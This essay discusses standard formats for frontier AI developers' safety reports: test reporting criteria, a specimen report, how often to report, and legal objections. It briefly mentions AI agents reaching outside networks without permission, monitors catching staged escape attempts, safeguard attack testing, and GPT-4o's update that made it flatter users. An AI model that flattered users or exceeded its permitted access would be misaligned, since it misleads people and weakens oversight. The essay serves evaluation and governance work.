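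Developers also make different choices about safety behaviour. Few would choose to make a model worse at mathematics, but one company may want its model to refuse a doubtful request while another wants its model to help, so a higher score on a refusal test can reflect a difference in policy. The formula also cannot distinguish between leading models once they all get perfect scores, as Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 did on OpenAI's test of keeping a password secret.

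Linking scores is a reasonable way to compare models' general capabilities when laboratories have run different tests. For safety behaviour, it is much more reliable to give every model the same test, search equally hard for each model's weaknesses, and report refusals, jailbreaks and false statements separately.

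## A yearly report designed for comparison

Common tests and linked scores are of little use if developers report them differently or omit the settings needed to interpret them. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several standard report formats. Each addresses one part of the problem, and together they supply most of what a comparable yearly report would need.

### What the proposals require, and how far developers meet them

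*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* bases its proposal on the regular reports that social media companies publish. Those companies chose what to report, so they could include only what made them look good. The paper therefore proposes that someone other than the developer choose the contents, that all developers follow the same structure, and that they explain how they calculated each figure. It suggests using the 100 indicators of the Stanford transparency index, much as companies did for the index's 2024 edition.

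A developer can publish a result without giving readers enough information to interpret it. Google, for example, compared its Gemini model with GPT-4 on a knowledge test, although the two models had received quite different prompts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It sets out a reporting standard with 28 criteria and provides a three-page template to help developers meet them. To meet the standard, a developer must explain which danger the test concerns, how it built and graded the test, how hard it tried to get good answers from the model, how uncertain the score is, how human experts performed, and what it concluded. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a poor test.

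Developers' system cards from the spring of 2025 fell well short of STREAM. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three of the more detailed cards against the standard, which all three researchers had helped to write. The table shows the test each developer reported best.

| Model | Criteria at least partly met | Criteria that applied |
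|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 | 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 |

No developer gave a sample question, described its elicitation in full or specified what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong. But 16 of the 23 criteria that the researchers counted were each partly met by at least one developer, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying each other. These system cards came out before STREAM did, and later ones may be better.

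Missing explanations can hide a real change. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology lab troubleshooting. It had used an easy version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but few readers would have realised that it could hide progress.

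*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) used software to collect more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the results, the source omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. In 98.2% of cases, only one party had reported a given model's result on a given benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. Most of these models are far from the frontier, and the software may have missed settings that developers described elsewhere.

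Charnock and colleagues propose questions about the models that developers use internally. If a company can't answer them all, they would start with four:

- which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it plans to respond
- how the models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- what safeguards it uses
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

Only the last question has a numerical answer, and even that answer depends on what counts as a review. One expert may glance at a change that another would spend an hour testing.

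Zhu's proposed list of changed promises would also show whether each change strengthened or weakened the promise. Without such a list, an auditor who reads only the current framework will treat a quietly weakened promise as the standard. Anthropic has come closest to providing one by publishing marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but in the one Zhu traced, readers could not tell whether two of the five material changes strengthened or weakened a promise.

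### A specimen report

A comparable report could combine these proposals in three parts. The entries below are invented.

| Part | Who produces it | Specimen entry |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed core | One testing body, for all developers | Hacking test of 400 tasks. Common harness, safeguards off, one attempt per task, $20 of computing per attempt. Model: 52% (95% range 47–57%). Anchor model: 40% (35–45%). |
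| Developer's own tests | The developer | Virology troubleshooting, 120 private questions, every correct answer required. Own harness, safeguards off, average of five runs. Model: 46%. Human specialists: 38%. Rule declared before testing: a score below 30% would rule out serious help to an attacker. Result: not ruled out. |
| Operating figures | The developer, from its records | Agents reached an outside network without permission 6 times in 2.4 million hours of work. Monitors caught 40 of 50 staged attempts. |

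In the fixed core, every developer's model is tested on the same tasks with the same software and budget. The anchor model also provides a check on the testers. If it scores 40% one year and 46% the next on the same tasks, the test conditions have probably changed. The core should also include safety tests, such as having the same team spend a fixed amount of effort trying to break each model's safeguards, and counting the harmless requests each model refuses.

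One outside body can assess several rivals at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same four weeks. This was a pilot covering one kind of risk, so assessing the core of a yearly report would be a much bigger job. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, has published its own reports on unreleased models, so readers do not have to rely on the developer's summary.

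The developer's own tests can cover dangers that the core does not. They also let the developer show what its model can do in the software that customers use. The developer would declare these tests in advance, as sponsors of clinical trials declare the outcomes they will measure, and would attach Zhu's list of changed promises.

Operating figures need denominators to be comparable. A developer with six incidents in 2.4 million hours has a rate of 2.5 per million hours. A rival with three incidents in 300,000 hours has half as many incidents, but its rate is four times as high, at 10 per million hours.

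A reader also needs to know how many incidents the developer missed. Since the monitors in the example caught 80% of staged attempts, the six recorded incidents suggest that about 7.5 occurred, or 3.1 per million hours. This estimate will be too low if real incidents are harder to spot than staged ones, but it removes some of the advantage a developer would gain from careless monitoring. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* suggests a similar correction for misuse by customers, in which people check a random sample of conversations.

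A report needs to give the number of attacks tested even when a safeguard stops all of them. Suppose a safeguard stops 300 out of 300 independent attacks. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about 1% at 95% confidence, and at that rate a million attacks would produce 10,000 successes. Testers who want to rule out a rate of 0.1% need about 3,000 attacks without a failure. The attacks must also be independent. If the 300 consist of 30 prompts with ten slight rewordings each, the true failure rate could be nearly 10%.

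### Comparisons that such a report can support

Readers can most safely compare a developer's results with its own past results on the same test, because a developer's methods and customers usually change less from year to year than they differ between companies. Readers also need to know exactly which system the testers used. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users. OpenAI reversed the change within four days, but the model's name stayed the same, so a researcher who had tested "GPT-4o" a week earlier could not tell whether the results still applied.

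Dated version names don't solve this. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports 69,600 observations of the identifier that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers. Over two months, none of the six model names covered was stable enough to show which configuration had produced an answer. The testing body should therefore record the model's weights, instructions, filters and settings. It can identify the weights by a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file is altered.

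If all developers run the same test, readers can also compare their models against a common threshold. If the threshold on the hacking test is 30%, a model that scores 52% is above it and one that scores 12% is below it. A model that scores 28% has a 95% range of about 24–32%, which includes the threshold, so the report should call its result unclear. The threshold must be shared because two companies that each meet limits they set themselves may have very different models.

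Linked scores allow a rough comparison of general capability, though not of a particular danger, if the report gives the uncertainty.

A single safety ranking would not be defensible. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* warns that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against this one risk work, or to compare them across models. Even with perfect measurements, an overall ranking would depend on how much each risk counts. Suppose developer A scores 90 for preventing misuse and 60 for controlling its agents, while B scores 70 and 78. If both risks count equally, A leads 75 to 74. If misuse counts for 40% and control for 60%, B leads 74.8 to 72.

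The publisher should not rank scores from developers' own tests either, as the two versions of the virology test show. It also should not rank incident rates if one company's agents mostly write code and another's answer customers' emails. Journalists may rank companies anyway, as they did with self-driving cars, but the publisher can at least leave out an overall total and print the uncertainty beside each score.

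### How often developers should report

Epoch AI found in 2026 that models stay at the top of its capability index for a median of about seven weeks. A yearly report with a fixed date would have a 13% chance of falling within a seven-week lead (7 ÷ 52), and a quarterly report would have a 54% chance (7 ÷ 13). A late report is a poor early warning, but it is still useful because many customers keep using a model after a better one appears.

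Anthropic already reports more often than yearly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires Risk Reports, which are broader than system cards. The policy says they will explain how the company's models could cause a catastrophe, how its safeguards reduce that risk, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. They appear every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The 186-page August edition disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. A report due only at release would have omitted that model.

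Regular reporting also gives a company a chance to correct itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic missed in its first Risk Report, in February. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real-world danger, but it raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that other problems of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

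Frequent reports can still be unconvincing. The evaluator METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that this section of the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR had seen some confidential material as well as the published text. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* values the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, has had the power to request an outside review. The Trust had not done so for the August edition, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi.

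| Timing | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | All developers report on the same period, and outsiders have time to check the figures | Most leading models lose the lead before the next report |
| Quarterly | Covers internal models and recent incidents | More work, often with little new to report |
| At each release | Customers get results when they choose a model | Omits internal models and anything that happens after release |

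Charnock and colleagues recommend reporting on internal models every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever comes first. If little has changed, the developer could mostly reaffirm its last report. But developers would decide what counts as significant, and those that change their models often might rush their reports.

No single reporting interval suits all three parts of the specimen. Developers could publish core results and their own tests at each release, and operating figures every quarter, with every developer covering the same months. These reports would provide the warnings. A yearly edition would then collect the results, correct earlier errors, list changed promises and cover models that the company never released. The testing body could also run the year's main models side by side for this edition to compare them.

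### Objections

Some details of a test for dangerous capabilities could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers withhold them if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, reads the full version and publishes a statement about it. If an exact score might show attackers which model to use, the developer could report only whether the model crossed the threshold. Readers would have to trust the body that checked the full version, so the rules that keep auditors independent would matter here too.

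Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers first tell regulators how an internal model relates to their public ones, then publish this information after a short delay. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* advises a company that withholds an answer to keep the heading and explain why it left the answer out, so readers can tell a refusal from an oversight.

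The cost is harder to judge because Charnock and colleagues do not estimate it. They expect most of the expense to come from listing the internal models and setting up the process, since developers already produce much of the material for system cards and confidential filings. Reuel and colleagues warn that filling in new forms by hand duplicates work, which is one reason they extract results with software. Anthropic suggests that a single analysis could cover a broad group of models. The core would need new funding, which could come from a fee on the largest developers.

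Companies might also treat a required minimum as the maximum. One that now publishes 186 pages could decide that a short standard form is enough. This is a real danger if lawmakers base the form on the weakest reports, but they could instead base it on the best existing practice for each criterion, which would have required more of all three developers in Reed and colleagues' comparison. Voluntary reporting can also decline without a mandate. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* describes a steep decline since 2021 in new voluntary reporting by the major social media platforms.

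If the tests never change, developers may train their models to pass them. Keeping the questions secret only partly prevents this, because the developer's logs can record any questions that the testing body sends to its servers. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a company could use such records to work out what its examiners ask. The testing body could run the model on computers that the developer cannot monitor, or use each sensitive question only once. It could also replace a quarter of the tasks every year and keep the rest for a time, so that the anchor model links the old test to the new one.

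In the United States, developers might argue that a reporting duty violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court reviewed a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that these requirements were probably unconstitutional because they compelled companies to express views on controversial subjects. California later agreed not to enforce them. According to *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, the Supreme Court has applied different standards to different kinds of disclosure, but the government must always show that a requirement is "appropriately tailored to a sufficiently important goal".

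A duty to report test scores, settings and incident counts looks legally safer than the law in that case, because these are facts about a product. The core might be safer still, since the testing body would publish the results and the developer would only have to provide access. A developer would have a better argument against having to say how much catastrophic risk it considers acceptable. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by putting such judgments and the figures in separate requirements, so that a court could strike down one and leave the other in force.
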